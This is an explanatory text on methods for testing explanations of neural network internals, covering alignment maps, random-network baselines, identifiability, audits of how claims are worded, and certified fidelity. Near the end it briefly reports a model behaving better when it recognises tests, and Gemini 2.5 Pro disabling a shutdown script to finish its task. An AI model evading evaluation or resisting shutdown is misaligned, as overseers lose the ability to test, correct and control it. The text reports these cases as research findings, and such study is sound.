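### Searching for an alignment

Networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose an adding network has two hidden neurons that mix S with the third number, Z:

h₁ = S + 3Z

h₂ = S − Z

output = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

On 1 + 2 + 3, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ are 12 and 0, and the output is 6. On 4 + 5 + 6, they are 27 and 3, and the output is 15. If one neuron stored S, copying its value from the second run to the first would change S to 9, leave Z at 3, and give an output of 12. Copying only h₁ gives 13.5, and copying only h₂ gives 7.5, so neither neuron stores S. But the two together determine both variables, because S = (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 and Z = (h₁ − h₂)/4. Changing S to 9 and leaving Z at 3 requires hidden values of 18 and 6, which give the predicted output of 12.

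The rule that turns (h₁, h₂) into (S, Z) is an alignment map. It has to be reversible so that researchers can translate the activations into new coordinates, replace one coordinate, and translate back. In distributed alignment search, they fix how many coordinates each variable gets, then train the map to make the network's outputs after replacements match the algorithm's predictions. They measure accuracy on pairs they did not use for training. The original method allowed only rotations of the activations.

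One early success involved a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees, in which they decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. In a network trained on this task, Geiger and colleagues report finding no groups of neurons that corresponded to the steps "compare the first pair" and "compare the second pair". They found variables for both steps after rotating the activations.

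### Two algorithms for one adding network

Another adding network has three hidden neurons that copy the inputs and an output neuron that adds all three at once. Copying the values of the first two hidden neurons from a run on 4 + 5 + 9 into a run on 1 + 2 + 3 gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as expected if the network starts by adding the first two numbers. Copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, as expected if it starts by adding the last two. Both hypotheses pass for every pair of runs, although no neuron ever holds either partial sum. The tests correctly show that the output depends on any two of the numbers only through their sum, but not that the network adds those two in a separate step.

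The network with mixed neurons does rule out one of the hypotheses. It has identical activations for 4 + 5 + 9 and 5 + 4 + 9, so a replacement from either must have the same effect. If the network first added the last two numbers, replacements from these sources should give 15 and 14. No alignment map, however complicated, could make this hypothesis pass, because the network has lost the information the map would need.

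Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a network loses no information and the choice of map is unrestricted, every algorithm for the task passes. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite, as with texts or digital images
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
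- at every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm. Since the activations at each layer identify the input, a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them, whether or not the network does, and give each variable its own coordinate. After a replacement, the map can translate the new coordinates into activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer.

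The last assumption restricts "every algorithm" to those that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, so the theorem does not imply that a network that adds could pass for one that multiplies. The theorem also covers only replacement values that actual inputs, or other such replacements, can produce.

### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues went further by including networks that cannot do the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the name task from the research on GPT-2 small. The proposed algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". The alignment maps were reversible neural networks.

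With these maps, the algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly at every size. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less accurately. An eight-layer map fit the largest model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. The fit of maps limited to rotations followed the model's progress much more closely. On the task of comparing two pairs, the complicated maps achieved over 80% accuracy even in a small network with random weights.

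A random network has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied it. The same worry applies to powerful probes, which can learn a property themselves instead of finding it in the activations. Testing the maps on new sentences did not reveal the problem, because they generalized to those. But when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. A map that works only for names it was trained on is unlikely to describe how the model handles names in general.

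### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early answers required only a map from physical states to computational states that preserves the transitions between them. Critics argued that such maps are too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on which maps are allowed.

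A circuit that decides whether two pairs show the same relation illustrates the choice. One part compares the objects in the first pair. Another part works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies that answer, so the first part never affects the output. A suitable translation can still recover a variable for "the second pair matches" from the two parts, and the circuit then counts as implementing the two-step algorithm. But setting one variable of that algorithm can require replacing a whole function in the circuit, a much stranger operation than overwriting an activation.

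Restricting the maps to linear ones is natural because later layers can easily read information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody knew of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. But some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols do require one, because they encode a symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their size.

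Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not cover linear maps, but allowing only linear maps is justified only if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, a failed search may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple. They found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even their linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, which suggests that those maps had also learned some of the task.

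### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later found that linear maps can also create false matches. It describes how a map can join two unrelated directions in the activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output.

Here is a simplified version of one of their examples. Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject in an activation d, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another activation, n, controls the verb: the model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. Now take the absurd hypothesis that the model uses plural verbs for women, and choose the coordinates

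u = d

v = n − d

This is a reversible linear map. For a sentence about a man, u = −1 and v = 0. Replacing u with 1, its value in a sentence about a woman, while keeping v at 0 gives n = u + v = 1, so the model writes "are". A sentence about a woman has v = −2, and replacing its u with −1 gives n = −3, so the model writes "is". Both replacements match the hypothesis because the map forces n to change with d, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

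Sutter and colleagues found such a map in Pythia-1B. It rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to just two coordinates. They also proved that an invertible linear map of this sort exists whenever one direction splits the inputs into two tight, well-separated groups and another direction reliably controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone is enough.

The hypothesis about women and plural verbs is easy to reject because the unmodified model writes "the woman is". A plausible hypothesis is more likely to mislead. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark included the hypothesis that language models do the same. If they do, replacing the carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible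 map did.

The match appears to be false. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions had no measurable effect on average, so the chosen ones matter little, if at all. Other parts of the network could have compensated for the removal, but two other results also suggest that the match is false. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The same kind of map could also use the carry information to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

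For comparison, Sutter and colleagues looked for a variable that the model plausibly does use, whether the subject is singular or plural. The same direction could both distinguish the inputs and change the verb. It is therefore useful to supplement interchange interventions by checking whether one direction does both and whether removing the proposed variable lowers performance. The results on addition do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it could store one non-linearly.

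### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Researchers can count the explanations that pass if the network is small enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

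A circuit-first search for explanations tried every part of the network that could run by itself. It found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logical steps. An algorithm-first search started with two algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms passed, with 159 such matches in total.

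Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on logical functions of two inputs and varied the size of the hidden layers:

| Search | Explanations of the XOR network | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one in the circuit-first search. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four functions made no further significant difference.

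The large circuit-first counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding an idle neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit, and reporting the smaller one is not a serious mistake. The circuits also only had to give the right answers by themselves, which is a weaker requirement than responding to interventions as the full network does. The algorithm-first results are harder to dismiss because two different algorithms passed every interchange intervention in the same network.

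Large networks are too big for a complete count of working circuits. In one larger image classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 working circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for one network and one high-level model, there can be several alignments, or maps between the two.

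### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which Méloux co-wrote, argues that research on neural networks has similar problems and needs a statistical framework. It defines an explanation task by three choices:

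- a set of queries about the network, with a weight for each, such as "what would the output be if this activation were 1?"
- a class of admissible explanations, such as circuits or linear probes
- an error measure D for comparing an explanation's answers with the network's

The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries q:

L(e) = E_q[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

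Interchange intervention accuracy equals 1 − L(e) in the special case where the queries are the possible replacements, the admissible explanations are ways of aligning an algorithm with the activations, and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

The framework separates four kinds of failure that researchers often describe together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the sample of data, the random seed or the settings of the method, or comes from testing too many things at once.
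- **Misspecification:** even the best admissible explanation answers the queries badly, as when researchers allow only linear maps but the network stores the variable non-linearly.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations answer the queries equally well, like the two orders of addition in the network that copies its inputs.
- **Mismatch:** researchers measure something other than what they claim, for example when they cite a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network uses a property.

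### Tests against randomized networks

To guard against dead salmons, researchers can apply the same method to networks with the same design but random weights. If b of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In the name task, every random network would have matched a perfect score, so p would have been 1. The trained models' high accuracy with complicated maps was therefore no evidence that they used the algorithm.

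*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 random networks for each of three tasks. Probes for whether a film review is positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. For the third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of places, the comparison kept the numbers that represent each word in Pythia-160M and randomized only the layers that process them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model clearly beat the randomized versions by its final layers, so training had added information about location beyond what the word representations contained.

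The comparison measures only what the trained layers add. Most layers of BERT may still contain information about parts of speech, since a word alone often reveals its part of speech. Researchers can use other comparisons for other questions, such as a network with a single block of layers randomized or a partly trained network.

Comparing how well an explanation fits a trained network and random networks can rule out an explanation that would fit almost any network. But two incompatible explanations of a trained network can both fit it better than they fit random networks.

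### Why asking fewer questions does not help

Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. An explanation is a set of components that supposedly does the work, with everything outside the set fixed at 0. Changing a component outside the set should then have no effect. The table compares the possible explanations with the network itself:

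| | Output on ordinary inputs | X = 0, set A to 1 | X = 0, set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Same as X | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | Same as X | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Same as X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Same as X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three explanations fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, and because A and B are interchangeable, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. The two interventions rule out all but the explanation that includes both.

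Narrowing the set of queries cannot single out one of several perfect explanations, because an explanation that answers every query perfectly still does so after a query is deleted. Other explanations may then become perfect too. If no admissible explanation is perfect, this argument does not apply, and a different set of queries can change which explanation scores best. But a researcher who picks the queries to favor one explanation has not found evidence for it.

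Adding queries is therefore the main remedy when a network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behavior, but it is hard to know which queries to add. In this small example, we could see that A and B were duplicates. In a large network, two pathways may duplicate each other on some prompts but not on others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

When explanations are too flexible, as with unrestricted maps, the better remedy is to restrict which ones are admissible. Researchers can limit the maps, prefer simpler circuits, or assign prior probabilities to explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to decide between explanations, and ask whether an entirely different one should be rejected just because it involves one more neuron.

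### Recovering the right variables

A more ambitious approach is to prove that, under stated assumptions, only one set of variables fits. Researchers in causal representation learning, who try to recover hidden variables from measurements that mix them, look for such proofs.

They need assumptions because the measurements alone are usually not enough. Suppose two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

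u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and follow the same bell curves. Nothing in the data can tell us whether the real variables are the z's or the u's. But suppose a second setting raises the variance of z₁ to 4 and leaves z₂ alone. The z's are still independent, while u₁ and u₂ now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Someone who assumes that the hidden variables are independent in both settings can reject the u's. What remains unknown is only the order, sign and scale of the z's. The second setting helps for the same reason as in invariant causal prediction.

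Some theorems guarantee only that each group of learned coordinates corresponds to one real variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relates such groups to causal abstraction. It points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. An alignment that assigns a separate group of network variables to each of the algorithm's variables provides this information.

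The assumptions behind these theorems may not hold for language models. Concepts such as "medicine" and "hospital" are not independent, and changing the topic of a prompt changes many concepts at once. Méloux and colleagues warn that the constraints needed for a unique answer may be unrealistic.

### Realist and pragmatist responses

Researchers disagree about whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. Realists hold that a trained network implements a particular algorithm and that the purpose of the research is to find it. If several incompatible explanations get perfect scores, they consider the work unfinished. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view but argues that realists have even more reason to study identifiability, since they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

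A pragmatist judges an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare having several explanations that pass the same test to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on pragmatic grounds when they replied to Makelov and colleagues.

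Woodward's account partly supports each position. The two orders of addition predict the output of the network that copies its inputs equally well, so someone who needs only those predictions can use either. But it would be wrong to say that the network adds the first two numbers before the third, because that implies an intermediate result that could be changed separately from the numbers that produced it, and the network has no such result.

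The carry in Llama is a harder case for pragmatists. They can use the map to lower an answer by 10, which is a real form of control. But removing the carry variable barely changed the model's accuracy, whereas anyone who had concluded that the model relies on it to add would have expected many errors. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on which interventions people plan to make, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

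## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support the sentence "changing this variable can lower the model's answer by 10", but not "the model adds by carrying the one". A paper could use either sentence to describe the same result, but the second would lead readers to expect the wrong things of the model. Several researchers have recently checked how well the wording of published claims fits the experiments behind them.

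### What each kind of evidence about refusal supports

Joshi and colleagues go through the refusal example rung by rung. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher can write on that basis that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

If changing the activations leads to more refusals, the researcher can write that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, and the intervention may not work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). It would also be wrong to write that Kazei's push made the model refuse, because most of the answers it produced only opened like refusals.

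On the third rung, the claim is about a single prompt. Suppose a model complied with a harmful request but refuses when the researcher reruns the prompt with one activation changed. The researcher can write that this change would have caused a refusal in this case. The result doesn't show whether the change would cause a refusal on other prompts.

For steering, Joshi and colleagues also describe what would justify going from "adding this vector produces refusals" to the stronger claim "the model has a refusal variable". They ask for evidence that the vector works on different kinds of prompts, affects a limited part of the activations, and combines predictably with other interventions.

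### A pilot study of 186 claims

To find out how often wording goes beyond the evidence, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of AI models. Each claim got one score from 1 to 3 for the rung of its method and another for the rung of its wording. The gap is

gap = max(0, wording − method)

For example, a probe scores 1 and the verb "encodes" scores 3, so "the model encodes X" has a gap of 2 if the only evidence is a probe. One claim had no method score. The others came out as follows:

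| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% | Wording matches the method |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% | Patching, reported as "the circuit" |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% | A probe, reported as "encodes" |

53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the limited space in abstracts does not explain it. The rate was highest in papers on finding circuits, at 64%, and lowest in applied papers, at 35%.

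These figures depend heavily on the scorer. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores under human oversight, and seven language models then scored the same claims from fixed instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. The wording figure fell below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models gave the same wording score to only 34% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and Claude Opus 4.5 found only 42% when it used the fixed instructions. Even good agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the models were probably trained on much the same papers.

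The scoring rules are also debatable. They ignore hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". The study's own checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, so an author could follow the checklist and still receive the largest possible gap. The rules also put "the circuit" on the third rung because "the" implies that no other circuit performs the task. But Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that uniqueness is not a matter of rungs, because showing it requires ruling out alternatives. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell from 53.5% to 47%.

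Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the pilot as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper they used to calibrate the scores claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was more than its method could support, but several groups have replicated its results. The pilot does show that verbs like "encodes" don't reliably indicate which experiment someone ran. Writers can avoid this ambiguity by naming the operation, as in "patching this head restores the answer".

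### Validation is not identification

Choosing careful verbs does not help if a paper reports a score where it needs an argument. Lin and Liu call this "validation metric substitution", and their slogan is "validation is not identification". A validation metric, such as the share of a behavior that a circuit recovers, measures what happened when someone intervened. Identifying a mechanism requires a reason why the result points to that mechanism and not another.

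In the small network with a dormant pathway, patching along the wrong direction passed the test only because it opened that pathway, which the network does not normally use. Passing the test therefore identifies the right variable only if patching opens no such pathway.

Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions in ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of methods. One person coded the papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

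Some of these verdicts seem harsh. Lin and Liu recorded no test of assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2's name circuit. But the paper did test an assumption by measuring how incomplete the circuit was, and the circuit partly failed that test. Lin and Liu also fault it for not addressing the objection about parallel pathways, which Makelov and colleagues published a year after the paper.

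A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders:

| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test them? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it substitute a validation metric for identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

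κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the question about assumptions, the coders agreed on 57% of the papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this low figure strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state assumptions clearly. It could just as well mean that the coding rules were unclear. The number of papers that substituted a metric ranges from 19 to 26, depending on whether disagreements between coders are resolved in the paper's favor or against it.

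Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. An abstract rarely shows which sections a paper contains, so the evidence about full papers comes from the first ten. The case for stating assumptions does not depend on these counts, because a causal claim relies on its assumptions even when they are unstated.

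### A disclosure rule, applied to the name circuit

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from economics, where authors routinely say which assumptions let them infer a cause from their data. They propose that a paper on the internals of a model should:

1. State in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching.
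3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

They sketch how this would work for the name circuit. The abstract could say that, according to patching experiments, 26 attention heads cause GPT-2 small to prefer the right name in sentences of a certain form. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind that claim, and later findings help to fill in the rest:

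| Assumption | Evidence | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit includes every pathway for the behavior | Backup heads largely make up for ablated name movers, and the circuit leaves out most of the MLPs | It is "a circuit", and disabling it may not remove the behavior |
| Patching does not activate parallel pathways | Replacing a head's whole output avoids the problem found with single directions, but activations from two prompts may still combine abnormally | The heads can produce the effect, but may not do so normally |
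| The difference between the two names' logits captures the behavior | The measure does not change if a patch lowers both logits equally | The heads affect the choice between the two names, but perhaps not whether the model outputs a name at all |

The first assumption fails as stated, so the rule would have changed the wording of the claim but not the experiments. This is a modest benefit. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill such sections with boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that they contain real assumptions and tests.

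Stating assumptions also makes studies easier to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly. Lan et al. propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into minimal guidelines. There is still no agreed standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026) proposes its own framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims.

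### Certified fidelity

Even a well-worded claim can rest on too few tests, or on tests that someone stopped when the result looked good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a statistical remedy. The method requires researchers to choose a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity it certifies is the average score:

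θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

To compare a network with a simplified version of it, researchers make corresponding interventions in both and set Y to 1 if the two give the same answer. The average of Y is the fidelity F of the simplified version.

Researchers often watch such a score as results come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if they decide the number of tests in advance and look once. If they look repeatedly and stop when the interval supports their claim, the chance of a false conclusion rises above 5%. For ten independent experiments, the chance that at least one interval misses the truth is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Repeated looks at a growing sample share data, so the risk rises more slowly than it would across independent experiments.

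A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of tests n, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check after every test and stop whenever they like. A simple version divides the allowed error rate δ among all possible stopping points:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), with half-width √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n))

The δₙ add up to δ, so the total risk stays at 5% however often anyone looks at the results. This makes the interval wider. After 1,000 tests, its half-width is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the corresponding interval that allows only one look.

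Asiaee's preferred version is based on betting. It tests whether the true fidelity could be as low as 0.90 by having an imaginary gambler start with $1 and bet on agreement at odds that would be fair if the fidelity were 0.90. If it is 0.90, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching $20 rules that value out at the 95% level. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row are enough to reach $20. In the experiments, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 for a network identical to the original took 64 tests, compared with 889 for the simple version.

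Asiaee tested the sequences in 500 simulated evaluations under deliberately unfavorable conditions, checking the interval after every 10 tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true fidelity 96.6% of the time.

### Why fidelity depends on the interventions

Asiaee applied the method to a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The simplified versions reduced a layer of 512 hidden units to 256 or some other number. The interventions copied the values of randomly chosen units from a run on another image. This table gives the results for 256 units:

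| Method of simplification | Fidelity with half the units swapped | Fidelity with one in ten swapped | Tests to certify 0.90 at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.69 | 0.99 | 64 |
| Merge units using fitted formulas | 0.56 | 0.98 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 0.52 | 0.95 | 249 |

None of the simplified networks, whatever their size, reached 0.90 with half the units swapped. When only one in ten was swapped, all three methods in the table reached it, even the one that kept units at random. A fourth method, which set the removed units to zero, did about as well as guessing with half the units swapped and still fell short of 0.90 with one in ten swapped.

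Both tests used the same networks and differed only in the interventions. Milder swaps presumably change the original network's answer less often, so a simplified network can agree with it without responding correctly to the swaps that do change the answer. Suppose the simplified network is always right when a swap leaves the answer unchanged and right half the time when a swap changes it. Its fidelity is 0.95 if 10% of the swaps change the answer and 0.70 if 60% do. A fidelity score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution of interventions. Reporting the score separately for swaps that change the answer would reveal this weakness.

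The result also depends on the choice of score. With half the units swapped, one simplified network scored 0.67 when Asiaee compared only the final answers and 0.58 when the comparison used the full probabilities.

Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions they expect to fail. If they test one type four times as often as it occurs under Π, each of those results counts a quarter as much, so the weighted average still estimates fidelity under Π. In a small comparison, this did not reduce the number of tests needed. Showing that a poor simplification had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 118 tests with a method that learned from past failures, and 88 with ordinary sampling.

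Certification does not address identification, as Asiaee acknowledges. In GPT-2's name task, restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the preference for the right name on average, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. Both sets passed a 95% threshold. The certificates do not show that the other ten heads are irrelevant, because the three late heads' saved activations already contain the results of earlier steps. The certificates make the recovery scores trustworthy, but learning how the model finds the name still requires other experiments.

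### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers would rather judge methods by whether they help with a concrete problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now recommend proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress toward a larger goal.

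Their experience with sparse autoencoders led them to this view. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely these tools approximated activations, but learned little about whether the features were useful. They learned more by testing their prediction that probes using a few of these features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false.

Nanda and colleagues also cite Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to prove that no other vector would work.

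In this example, the evidence directly supports the causal claim "subtracting the vector raised the rate from 0% to 8% on these tests." But the developer also wants to know how the model will behave when it is not being tested. That practical goal requires a claim about the mechanism, because the prediction depends on whether subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of the test or made its behavior worse in some other way.

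Joshi and colleagues similarly reply, in general terms, that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recognize this danger and imagine a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Lan and colleagues add that "the model steers well" needs a definition before anyone can check it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it lacks an uncertainty estimate or a comparison such as a randomized network.

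The pragmatic view is strongest as advice about choosing methods. Success on a proxy task justifies a claim about how the model works only if the task tests a prediction that follows from the claim. Nanda and colleagues allow for this by counting tests of an explanation's falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks.

### Leaving exploratory work free

Researchers cannot list the assumptions behind a claim before they have a claim. They may start by looking through activations, reading a model's written reasoning or trying prompts, and discard most of what they find. Requiring a list at this stage would slow them down without protecting anyone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses from its framework, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist should not discourage exploration.

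The statistician John Tukey distinguished exploratory from confirmatory work when he coined the term "exploratory data analysis". As *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) explains, he recognized that scientists often cannot plan everything they will think of trying. In his view, they could explore freely, but later studies had to confirm any promising results. Exploratory work has since been difficult to publish and has brought little prestige, which gives researchers a reason to present it as something stronger.

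Confirming a finding requires new data. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small for a correlation with some property of the prompts, and none has one. A test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about seven heads anyway. Repeating the test on the same prompts will flag the same heads, but repeating it on new prompts will flag, on average, fewer than one of them.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers declare which analyses test hypotheses and which generate them. It also proposes that they disclose how many prompts they tried during development, since they may have kept a prompt because it produced the expected result. Nanda and colleagues suggest limiting the time spent on exploration. Their team explores freely for a set period, often about two weeks, and then looks for a task on which the findings make a difference.

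One of their investigations shows how quickly a hypothesis can become a tested claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied.

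### From evidence to wording

The following table gives the strongest sentence that each type of evidence supports, assuming that the experiment was sound, and a common overstatement.

| Evidence | Strongest warranted sentence | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| A probe that beats predictions from the prompt's words on new prompts | "These activations predict refusal better than the wording does." | "The model represents refusal here." |
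| A feature attribution | "Relative to this baseline, the method attributes 5 points of the score to income." | "A higher income would raise the score." |
| Changing an input and rerunning the model | "With a higher income entry and nothing else changed, the model would have approved this application." | "People with higher incomes are more likely to repay." |
| A model's stated reason | "The model's explanation cites income." | "The model refused because of income." |
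| Steering, compared with random vectors | "Adding this vector raises the refusal rate on these prompts more than random vectors of the same size do." | "This is the model's refusal variable." |
| Ablating a component, with no change in the output | "On these prompts, the model can do without this head." | "This head plays no part in the behavior." |
| Patching clean activations into a corrupted run | "Restoring these activations is enough to recover most of the behavior on these prompts." | "This is the circuit for the behavior." |
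| Accurate interchange interventions with a simple map, which random networks fail | "Under this map, the network responds to these replacements as the algorithm predicts." | "The network runs this algorithm." |
| A certified fidelity of 0.90 | "With 95% confidence, average agreement is at least 0.90 for these inputs and interventions." | "The explanation is 90% correct." |
| Tests that rule out every rival in a stated class | "Of the explanations considered, only this one fits the results." | "No other explanation is possible." |
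| Observational data and an assumed causal graph | "If this graph is right, changing X would change Y by this amount." | "The data show that X causes Y." |
| A randomized trial in the world | "On average, the discount raised renewals among these customers." | "The discount will raise renewals everywhere." |
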